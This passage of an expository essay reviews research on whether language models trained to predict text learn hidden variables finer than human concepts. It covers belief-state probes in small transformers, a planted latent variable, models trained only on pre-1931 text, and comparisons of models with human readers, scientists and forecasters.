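A model's variables can be coarser than the process that generates its data and still finer than human concepts. At the finest level, the process that generates human text includes the writers' brains, and no language model tracks individual neurons. If a model sorted sadness into ten kinds that psychologists don't distinguish, its variable would be finer than ours but still far coarser than neural activity. The emergence experiments give us a reason to expect models to learn summaries, but they can't show whether a model's summaries of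 people would match people's own. Finzi and colleagues expect that, with natural data and realistic amounts of computation, more computation will usually reveal more structure, so a sudden return to a short rule, as with rule 54, should be rare.

### Structure that is too costly to find

Some hidden inputs affect the text, but no realistic predictor can infer them. In the rule 30 experiment, every extra hidden cell doubled the number of possible starting rows, so five hidden cells leave 32 possibilities and fifty would leave about 10¹⁵. The pseudorandom generators from the previous section are the extreme case. Finzi and colleagues prove that their output has almost no epiplexity for any polynomial-time predictor. If a writer's circumstances affect the words in a similarly scrambled way, the loss in principle rewards a model for inferring them, but no realistic model will be able to.

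Even structure that a short, fast program could capture may be hard to learn. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle, regardless of how a learner would have to reach it. Its definition uses the best program within the time limit, which gradient descent may never find.

### Equal loss with different variables

A variable is identifiable if the data determine what it must be. The hidden states of a generator usually aren't identifiable from its output, as the simple nonunifilar source shows. A second machine could replace states A and B with a count, n, of the 1s since the last 0. It would emit a 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)) and otherwise a 1. Its output would have exactly the same probabilities as the original source's. A predictor could therefore hold beliefs about A and B or just keep a count, and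 no amount of text would favor one over the other.

More generally, Marzen and Crutchfield note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) reports that nobody had found a standard way to choose among the nonunifilar ones. But *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) explains that when a process has a finite unifilar model, there is only one with the fewest states. Its states correspond to groups of past sequences that lead to the same predictions about the whole future. *The Elusive Present* (2015) describes this as the coarsest grouping that preserves every prediction.

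The data therefore determine which pasts the best predictor has to tell apart, but not how it represents the difference. In the gardener's diary, a predictor could use "liked by bees" or "has ultraviolet markings" and get the same loss if both picked out the same plants.

A neural network can also encode the same information in different ways. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) shows that applying an invertible linear transformation to a network's final internal state leaves every token probability unchanged if the output layer is adjusted to match. This is fairly harmless here because no information is lost, but a researcher can't assume that any single number in the state stands for a concept.

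Hong also constructs a perfect next-token predictor with an extra variable that its output layer ignores. In his example the variable drifts at random, but it could equally be a concept that the predictions don't need, whether familiar or unfamiliar to humans. Because the variable doesn't affect the output, removing it wouldn't lower the loss. Finding an unfamiliar variable in a model with a low loss therefore doesn't show that the variable helped to lower it.

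The loss penalizes a model for merging texts that call for different predictions. Hong proves that if a network has the same internal state for two such texts, no output layer can correct for this, and gives a formula for the resulting excess loss. For the simple nonunifilar source, a predictor that treats every run of 1s alike has an excess loss of about 0.0075 nats per symbol, the gap between 0.477 and 0.470 in the table. An optimal model must therefore contain at least every distinction that affects its predictions.

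Those are predictions of the next token only, which can require less information than predicting everything that follows. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) define a belief state as a summary of the text so far that predicts the entire future as well as the text itself does. They point out that next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer forms one. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to put everything relevant into a single summary as it goes along. To encourage such summaries, the researchers add a second objective, where a small network must predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token.

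Teoh and colleagues compare the problem to early astronomy. Ptolemy's model, with the Earth at the center, accurately predicted what people saw in the sky, but it implied that the Moon was twice as far from the Earth at some times as at others. Someone who checked only the Moon's predicted position in the sky would never have found the mistake.

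## Experiments where the hidden variable is known

To find out which variables a predictor uses, researchers can train a network on text from a process they wrote themselves. Because they know the true hidden variable, they can look for it inside the network.

### Beliefs inside small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C generated by Mess3, the three-state process whose ideal beliefs form a fractal. For every possible input, they recorded the network's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state. Then they used linear regression to look for a plane in the network's activity where each input's position matched the ideal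 observer's belief.

The researchers found such a slice, and its points formed the predicted fractal, which sharpened gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs placed the other 80% accurately. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from just any activity.

Mess3 is an easy case, however, because each belief about its hidden state gives different probabilities for the next letter, so a network that gives the right probabilities has to carry the belief in some form. In a second process, called Random-Random-XOR, different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer who knows where each group of three begins will make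 the same prediction for the second bit whether the first was 0 or 1. But if the second bit turns out to be 1, the third will be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1.

This process has 36 ideal belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal states (an R² of 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for 31%. The network therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for predicting tokens after the next one. The researchers could recover all of these distinctions only by combining the activity of every layer.

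Low loss doesn't require a network to encode the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the same process perfectly without doing so. They didn't test whether their own networks use the encoded beliefs or update them by anything like Bayes' rule.

Nobody has names for the hidden states of Mess3, yet the network learned to track them from the letters alone. This counts against any version of the anchoring view on which prediction can produce only variables people already have. But the data contained no human concepts, so the experiment can't show what happens when a familiar concept predicts nearly as well.

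### Several hidden processes at once

Real text has many hidden causes at once, such as its subject, its author's mood and the grammar of the current sentence. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) imitated this by running five hidden processes in parallel and merging their outputs into one token at each step. Three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols and the other two each emitted one of four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. The network received each combination as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that it had five parts.

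A belief about any one of these processes consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so only two can vary freely. A predictor can represent five separate beliefs, which takes 10 dimensions, or one joint belief over all the combinations, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. When the processes are independent, the 10 dimensions hold the same information as the 242.

Training produced the compact version. Eleven dimensions held 95% of the variation in the network's activity, while a joint belief would have needed 135. Networks up to 480 dimensions wide gave similar results, which suggests that the network in the main experiment, at 120 dimensions wide, didn't learn the compact version just because it lacked space. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Even the codes that the network assigned to tokens before its first layer reflected the five hidden parts.

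The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs depend on each other, because if one part of a token looks very unlikely, the whole token is probably noise, and an ideal observer should ignore its other four parts too. Separate beliefs now predict worse than a joint one. The networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the noise level. They stayed close to that number with 20% noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions, which lowered the loss.

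So a network may track several hidden causes separately at first and learn how they interact only later, if doing so keeps lowering the loss. Some finer variables in real text could be such interactions, like a way of writing that appears only when someone is both tired and angry. On this evidence, we would expect a model to learn tiredness and anger before their combination. But as in Mess3, each belief in these experiments corresponded to a different next-token prediction, so the results are about how a network arranges information it needs to predict the next token.

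### A variable planted in natural-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text much closer to English. The open base model Gemma-2-2B served as the teacher and generated the text. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, to find directions in which to push the teacher's activity as it generated text. From about 16,000 features, Jerpelea chose eight that didn't occur together in natural text and that changed the teacher's word choice when boosted. Their meanings didn't matter, but Jerpelea tried to pick features that would be hard for a reader to spot.

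Jerpelea arranged the eight features in a ring and boosted exactly one at each token. The same feature stayed active for the next token with probability 0.95, and otherwise the boost moved to one of its two neighbors, so each feature stayed active for about 20 tokens on average. The position on the ring is the planted variable. The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, or about 102 million tokens.

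Each token depended only on the visible text and the current position on the ring. Jerpelea could therefore calculate the exact beliefs of an ideal observer who knows how the position moves and what the teacher would write in each of the eight states. Each token carries only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, and identifying one of eight equally likely states takes log 8, or 2.08 nats. An observer starting with no information would therefore need roughly 20 to 40 tokens, and by then the position has often changed. Knowing that the position can move only to a neighboring state helps, but the ideal observer still named the right state only 76.2% of the time.

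The student was a transformer with 110 million weights, which Jerpelea trained from scratch on the text alone. A linear probe of its activity matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and named the right state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Jerpelea also trained two control students and tested them on the same documents:

| Predictor | Training text | R² with ideal beliefs | Right state named |
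|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | None (knows the process) | 1 | 76.2% |
| Main student | Boost moves to a neighbor on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Jumping control | Boost jumps to any of the other seven | 0.41 | 52% |
| Plain control | No boosts | Low | Somewhat above chance |

The plain control shows how much a student could learn without the planted variable. It did better than chance because the eight features also occur in ordinary text, but its guesses didn't track the ideal beliefs. The large gap between this control and the other two students is the main evidence that training on the altered text taught them something about the hidden state.

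The jumping control is harder to interpret. Its training text differed from the main student's only in lacking the order of the ring. The same eight features each lasted just as long, so tracking the active one helped prediction nearly as much. The control's R² of 0.41 therefore means that most of the main student's success came from recognizing the eight features and adding up evidence for each. Learning how the variable moves accounts for at most the remaining 0.08, and for about six percentage points of accuracy in naming the state.

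To check this explanation, Jerpelea looked only at the part of each document before the first move, where knowing the order of the ring can't help. The two students performed equally well there, which makes it more likely that the difference elsewhere came from knowledge of the ring.

Jerpelea also looked for the ring inside the student by averaging the student's activity over all the tokens written in each state. In the later layers, the eight averages appeared in the right order around a circle. But a student that stored only the last few tokens would show the same order, since the previous state is always a neighbor of the current one. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first move, the circle disappeared from the two directions in which the averages varied most.

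A more targeted search found a weaker ring in other directions. The best circle in the true order accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. The mean over all possible orders is always 2/7, or about 29%, because a circle uses two of the seven dimensions in which eight averages can vary. Jerpelea compared all 2,520 ways of arranging eight states around a ring, and the true order ranked first. For both controls, the true order ranked near the middle. The student therefore learned something about the order, but the ring was a minor part of how it represented the states.

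This comes closer than the experiments with letters to testing whether a model learns variables that people have no word for. No human concept corresponds to a position on Jerpelea's ring, and the student had to learn that position alongside everything else needed to predict English. However, Gemma had already learned the eight features from text written mostly by people, and some may have familiar meanings. The way the features followed one another was new, but the evidence is weakest on that point. Jerpelea notes that the results come from a single setup. They are also correlational, since no experiment changed the student's internal belief to see whether its predictions changed.

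### Accurate predictions from other variables

The orbit experiments suggest the opposite. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, but its force predictions didn't follow Newton's law. A program that searches for a formula to fit those predictions found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance to the sun. The same method recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true positions, velocities and masses.

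Part of this comparison may be unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but when the sun is far heavier, that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. The transformer received only positions, so it had little chance to infer the mass, which the other model was given directly. But this can't explain why distance was missing from the formulas, because the positions determine distance.

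The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far. They then gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks a little further on a small sample of these labels. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on this test, and a transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71.

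The networks seemed to rely on something coarser than the board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves.

This result is compatible with the one for Random-Random-XOR, in which a network kept distinctions that the next token didn't require, because a network can represent a detailed variable and still use a cruder one when it has to generalize. Shai and colleagues looked for information anywhere in a network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network uses when it learns a new task from few examples. Earlier studies that used probes had also found the board state in the activity of Othello networks.

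Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on orbits switched to using Newtonian force when its input was limited to the most recent positions. In a network given two positions, a probe read the force from the network's activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 in a network given 100. The shape of the ellipse showed the opposite pattern, with an R² of about 0.998 for the network given 100 positions and 0.9 for the one given two.

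The network that used ellipses also made better predictions. Fitting a curve through many points averages out errors, while calculating forces from the last two positions lets errors build up. So a longer memory lowered the prediction error but moved the network away from Newton's variables. Better prediction can therefore make a model less likely to find the causes that scientists would call fundamental.

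In Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, Newton's variables are no finer than Kepler's. The central mass was the same in every orbit, so a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and the ellipse it follows. The two descriptions contain the same information about where the planet will go next, but they differ in how well they extend to new problems, such as the path of a rocket. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about whether a model will find a distinction that people have missed.

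### Clues scattered across documents

In all these experiments, each training sequence contained enough evidence to estimate its own hidden variable. On the web, the evidence for an unknown cause may be spread across many documents. A hundred doctors might each describe one patient with a new disease, without any of them seeing the pattern.

Vafa and colleagues cite more encouraging work on this problem, including *Connecting the Dots* by Treutlein and colleagues (2024). In its experiments, language models inferred an unnamed city or an unnamed function from clues in separate training documents. Suppose one document gives the distance from the unnamed city to Madrid, another the distance to Berlin and a third the distance to Rome. The first leaves a circle of possible places, and the second usually narrows these to two. A model that has learned all three distances can identify the city, although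 no single document is enough to do so.

This supports the argument about case notes, because it shows that training can combine facts that no single writer put together. But a model that identifies the city has matched the clues to a place it had already learned about, and with a new disease there would be no existing concept to match. The function experiments are closer to that case, since a function needn't have a name, but people can easily understand a rule that links one number to another.

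### What carries over to web text

The hidden variables in these experiments are much easier to learn than most of those on the web would be. In Jerpelea's text, nearly every token carried evidence about the planted variable. None of the experiments tested a signal as rare as the one in the earlier example, where the difference between the two kinds of patient mattered at only one token in a million.

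Jerpelea also chose the planted variable to be unrelated to anything else in the text. Natural variables overlap, so a model that tracks patients' ages may already have captured some of the difference between two diseases.

Another problem is that the first experiments by Shai and colleagues were small, with at most five hidden states and three different tokens. They note that in natural language, an ideal belief would have more dimensions than a model's residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed version. It is an open question which distinctions would survive. Presumably the model would first lose those that lower the loss least, which may well include rare unnamed variables. In a footnote to a later paper, the researchers suggest that large models are under extreme pressure to track causes separately, because the space this saves grows exponentially with the number of causes.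 This is a reasonable guess, but their largest networks were only 480 dimensions wide.

Someone studying a web-trained model also doesn't know the true hidden variables. For every probe in this section, the researchers had to know the hidden variable, or the correct belief about it, in advance. Liu and colleagues say this of their own method, which could find Newton's force only because they already knew what it was. The same kind of probe can check a guess about a variable in a commercial model, but it can't discover an unknown one.

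Finally, Jerpelea changed the writer's internal activity directly, so the planted variable didn't have to pass through a person's mind to reach the text. The change is most like a mood that the writer doesn't notice, and the experiment therefore supports the idea that a model can learn unnamed facts about writers. Whether a model can also learn facts about the world that writers failed to notice depends on how much evidence of those facts still reaches the text, which the designers of this experiment controlled completely.

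### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can use historical text to partly check what a model has learned from real human writing. If the model has read nothing written after a certain year, they can test whether it has picked up ideas that people reached only later. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't work well because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old documents.

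*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest models, talkie. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers measured its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise around the cutoff dates of its models.

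These curves confirm that the cutoffs mostly work, but they provide little evidence about concepts. The names and vocabulary in a description of the Moon landing could lead talkie to assign it a low probability, even if the model understood rockets well. No model could predict from older text who would win an election in 1960.

A better test is whether a model can use an idea that came after its training text. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on pre-1931 text on Python, a programming language created decades later. They showed each model a few example programs, asked for new ones and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie received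 a function that shifts each letter of a message forward by five places and had to write one that reverses the shift. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but mathematicians had that idea long before 1930. The new part, Python, was in the prompt. The result shows that a model can apply old concepts in a new setting, not that it can form a concept its sources lacked.

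The developers also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. They suggest similar tests with later inventions, such as the helicopter and the photocopier, but report no results for any of these. A failure would be hard to interpret because Talkie is small by current standards and much of its training text contains scanning errors. In the developers' experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only about 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Discovering relativity also takes long reasoning, so a model might track a useful new distinction and still be unable to build a theory from it.

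A success could also be misleading because later text may have leaked into the training data. Old documents sometimes carry the wrong date or include a modern introduction, and talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* checks for such leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got in. According to the paper, even a correct answer about an earlier event could have come from a modern account.

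A smaller discovery than relativity would better test whether a model learns finer variables. Researchers identified the Rh blood factor around 1940. Before then, doctors had described families in which the first baby was healthy and later ones had severe jaundice, but they had no concept of the mismatch between a mother's blood and her baby's that often causes this. Someone could write new case notes in the style of the 1920s, based on families whose blood types are known, and check whether a model trained on pre-1931 text separates the Rh cases from other jaundice better than the medical categories of the time would allow. The notes would have to leave out anything doctors of the period couldn't have observed. The training text would also need much stricter checks for later material than talkie's had, because a few leaked pages from a 1950s medical textbook could produce the same result.

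## People and language models compared as predictors

If learning to predict text gives models concepts that people lack, models should at least predict text better than people do. In direct tests, even fairly small models have done so. But they could predict better because they were trained on more text than people read and retain more of it, without using any concept that people lack.

### Guessing the next token

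A commonly cited 2020 presentation claimed that people predicted text better than GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a study whose participants rated how human various sentences looked and made no predictions. The figure came from extending a curve fitted to weak models far beyond their data.

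Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people play a guessing game. Each player read the start of a random web text, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and moved on to the next token. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same texts, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every player.

One objection is that people don't think in tokens. A player who expects a long or rare word may not know whether the model's vocabulary splits it, or where. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the narrowing came from removing split words, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models have more information about than people do.

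The players were also beginners. Even the seven who made more than 500 guesses each had only about five hours of practice, and they scored between 26% and 32%. That is too little practice to show how well people can learn to predict tokens. The researchers think that some people might beat models with around a billion weights after enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

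Accuracy is also not what the loss measures. The loss depends on probabilities, and nobody can write those down for 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people instead saw two candidates, the true next token and one produced by a small model, GPT-2 small, and said how likely each was to be the true one. These comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If r(x, y) is how many times as likely as the true token y a person thinks x is, then

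p(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y), summed over every token x, including y itself.

For example, if only two other tokens are possible, one half and the other a quarter as likely as the true token, the true token has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. The researchers sampled about ten alternatives for each text and weighted them to represent the whole vocabulary.

By this measure, too, people did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights. The size of the gap is uncertain because the method pooled the answers as though all the players had the same probabilities in mind, and players could choose only from 11 fixed values between 1% and 99%. Some also found the scoring hard to understand. The researchers think part of the human loss came from people being bad at stating probabilities rather than from poor expectations about the text.

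People wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2 even though they were worse at predicting the next token. Prediction requires assigning probabilities to all the plausible continuations, not just finding a good one. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a model must therefore use capacity on features that don't affect how well the text reads. They warn researchers who study models' internals to expect a model to represent more information about a text than the researchers have.

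### Reading times

People may predict better than they can report. Psychologists therefore measure how fast people read, since readers slow down at words they didn't expect. In one method, a reader presses a key to reveal each word and a computer records the time between presses. In another, a camera tracks how long the eyes rest on each word. Researchers then check how well a model's surprisal explains the reading times.

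*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews two decades of work comparing language models' predictions with human reading times. In the earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but in studies from about 2022 onward the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen reproduce both trends with models of many sizes on two sets of texts, one of articles and stories and the other of newspaper editorials. As the models predict the next word better, their surprisal fits reading times more closely up to a point, and then less and less closely. The best predictors give high probabilities to words at which people slow down.

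This partly answers the objection about practice, because the readers were doing something they had done since childhood and nobody asked them for a probability. Reading times also depend on things other than prediction, so they don't exactly measure the probability a reader gave each word, but they suggest that models expect many words that skilled readers don't.

Oh and Linzen attribute the gap to two kinds of memory. The first is models' long-term memory of their training text. In their example, a reader who doesn't know or has forgotten where Elvis Presley was born can't predict the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". An English-speaking child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 models trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also sometimes memorize a passage after only a few exposures.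 Consistent with this explanation, one analysis found that models gave proper names much lower surprisal than people's reading times would suggest, and that the mismatch was worse in larger models. Another study trained models on biology and physics textbooks. Some of this training improved the match with readers who knew the subject, but too much made it worse.

The second is short-term memory for the text being read. A transformer can use any earlier word, even one thousands of words back, while a person reading a long Russian novel may forget who a minor character is. When a text repeated a passage, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predicted those words less accurately, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

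Short-term memory may also explain why models handle misleading sentences more easily than people do. Most people stumble over "The old man the boat" because they read "the old man" as a phrase before discovering that "man" is a verb. Language models' surprisal implies only mild difficulty, possibly because a model can keep both readings open. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that researchers have consistently found that surprisal underestimates human difficulty, in models of different sizes and designs.

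Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary, since most of it consists of correlations in ordinary texts. Some studies intervened by limiting a model's access to earlier words, which usually brought its surprisal closer to human reading times. To test long-term memory, Oh and Linzen propose timing people as they read sentences about real people and places, then asking them which of the facts they already knew. To test short-term memory, they suggest having people read a text in which a list appears twice, and varying the length of the list and the amount of text between the two appearances.

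If they are right, models can be superhuman predictors without having finer concepts than people have. Anyone could learn a fact like "Tupelo" or remember the characters in a novel. Remembering a fact can lower the loss on a word far more than a finer distinction would, as the earlier comparison with the two kinds of patient showed.

But memory may not explain the whole gap. A direct test would be to give a model about as much reading as a person gets and make it forget as a person does. If it still predicted better than people, its lead would need another explanation. In a yearly competition called BabyLM, teams already train models on 100 million words or fewer, though Oh and Linzen say it isn't yet known whether this limit removes the models' memory advantages.

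### Separating memory from meaning

Some studies have tried to measure how much a model's predictions depend on remembered sequences of words and how much on their meaning. Jacobs and Grobol's *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the predictions of Pythia base models, which have between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, with people's answers in a cloze task, where they fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence. At least 100 people had completed each of 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a".

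A simple program can predict a word by counting which words have followed the previous four on Wikipedia. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with those of a model with 70 million weights, but only 0.44 with those of the largest model. The larger models' rankings of people's answers were also closer to people's own rankings. So as these models grew, they relied less on short word sequences and more on what would make sense in the sentence.

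This is evidence of abstraction as well as memory, but the abstraction brought the models closer to people. For the sentence about bees, people's top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model's top five included "swarm", "bee" and "colony", along with word beginnings that probably stood for "hive" and "wasp". A smaller model's top five included "new" and "pest". But even the largest model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to answers that three-quarters of people had chosen. Jacobs and Grobol think that larger models predict more suitable words because they can memorize more, so memory and abstraction aren't fully separate explanations.

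The sentences also limit what the study can show. Psychologists wrote them for people to complete, and the correct answers were the ones people gave. A model that had learned a distinction people don't make would have gained nothing from it here, and might have scored worse.

In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) asked why probabilities from language models explain reading effort better than cloze answers do, and found evidence for three reasons. First, cloze answers have low resolution, because a word that one person in a thousand would choose will usually not appear among the answers of 100 participants. Second, models distinguish better between words with similar meanings. Third, they give more accurate probabilities to rare words.

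The second reason could mean that readers make fine distinctions between similar words without being able to report them, and that the models have learned to make them too. Or the models may make distinctions that readers don't, and match reading effort for some other reason. Nair and Oh call for experiments to test whether human prediction is as sensitive to these differences. Even if it isn't, knowing better when writers choose "sofa" over "couch" would be a finer variable only in a narrow sense, since linguists could describe the difference in familiar terms.

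### Predicting the results of experiments

Memory should help a model less when the answer didn't exist at the time of training. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known test of this kind. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the real abstract.

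The researchers counted the version with the lower average loss per token as each model's choice. The models averaged 81.4% correct and a group of 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only the answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human average to 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the abstracts. A standard test found no sign of it, although the same test did detect memorization of the Gettysburg Address. Accuracy was no higher on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on the neuroscience literature, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

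The altered abstracts might also have read slightly less naturally than the originals, which would give the models a clue unrelated to neuroscience. When the researchers showed the models only the sentences that differed, accuracy dropped sharply. It also fell when they replaced the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same field. The models were therefore using each study's background and methods, though an edit could still fit its surroundings less smoothly than the original.

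BrainBench gives stronger evidence than the guessing game does that prediction can teach a model about the world beyond the text. It also resembles the direct method in Christiano's proposed test with news stories, because the models wrote no reasoning before answering. Luo and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help much, since they think results in neuroscience depend on many noisy signals spread across the field.

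Picking up many weak signals from thousands of papers could involve new concepts, but it doesn't have to. A model might have learned the usual findings about each brain region and drug more thoroughly than any one person, and combine them in familiar terms. It would then go past human concepts only in the mildest sense, by better estimating variables that people already use. Letting the experts search the literature would help show whether the models were using new concepts or just more findings. If the experts then matched the models, the models' advantage probably came from training on more papers than the experts had read.

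The most suggestive finding is that questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, while the models' correlation with the experts was only 0.15. We would expect this if models used different variables from people, but also if they used the same variables and had more information about some topics. Noise in the human averages would also lower the correlation with the experts.

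In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, some on the normal text and others on the text with every character in reverse order. The backward models had a higher loss but did at least as well on BrainBench. In both directions, a model with 124 million weights matched the experts and one with 774 million beat them. Question difficulty for the backward models correlated even less with difficulty for people, at 0.05 compared with 0.13 for the forward models.

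No person learns neuroscience from reversed text, so this task doesn't require reading the way people do. The researchers conclude that transformers are general pattern learners and shouldn't serve as evidence about how people process language. But both sets of models learned from the same neuroscience papers, so reading text in reverse need not lead to different concepts. Such small models could match experts, which also suggests that success on the test depends more on broad knowledge of typical findings than on a deep theory of the brain.

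Later tests gave less impressive results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated a question.

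The BrainBench models were more likely to be right when their confidence was higher, if we measure confidence by the difference in loss between the two abstracts. Part of the contrast with Sehwag and colleagues' results may come from the method, since they asked models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to state their confidence in words. Post-training may also have contributed, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that it can break the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

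How researchers draw out a model's knowledge affects how well it predicts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two AI research ideas had worked better. Off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even with a tool for finding related papers. The paper takes this as a sign that models need suitable preparation for the task, so a low score doesn't establish that they lack the relevant knowledge.

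### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests cover events that haven't happened yet, so contestants can't remember the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular tournament for AI systems (bots) and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Typical questions in early 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus combines the ten best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

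| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals won every season, but their lead in 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. In spring they did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season. By summer only four did, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

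Results on other questions support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares models with people who have an exceptional forecasting record. This comparison calls for caution because, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the human scores come from a single round in 2024 and the models now answer different questions. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams forecast the same events.

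These contests give little evidence about the concepts a model learns by predicting text, even when a bot matches the best human forecasters. The bots read the news before forecasting. The winner in spring, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined many forecasts. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots instructs a model to write down what will happen if nothing changes, then one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Good human forecasters have these habits, so a bot that follows the prompt is at least partly using human methods.

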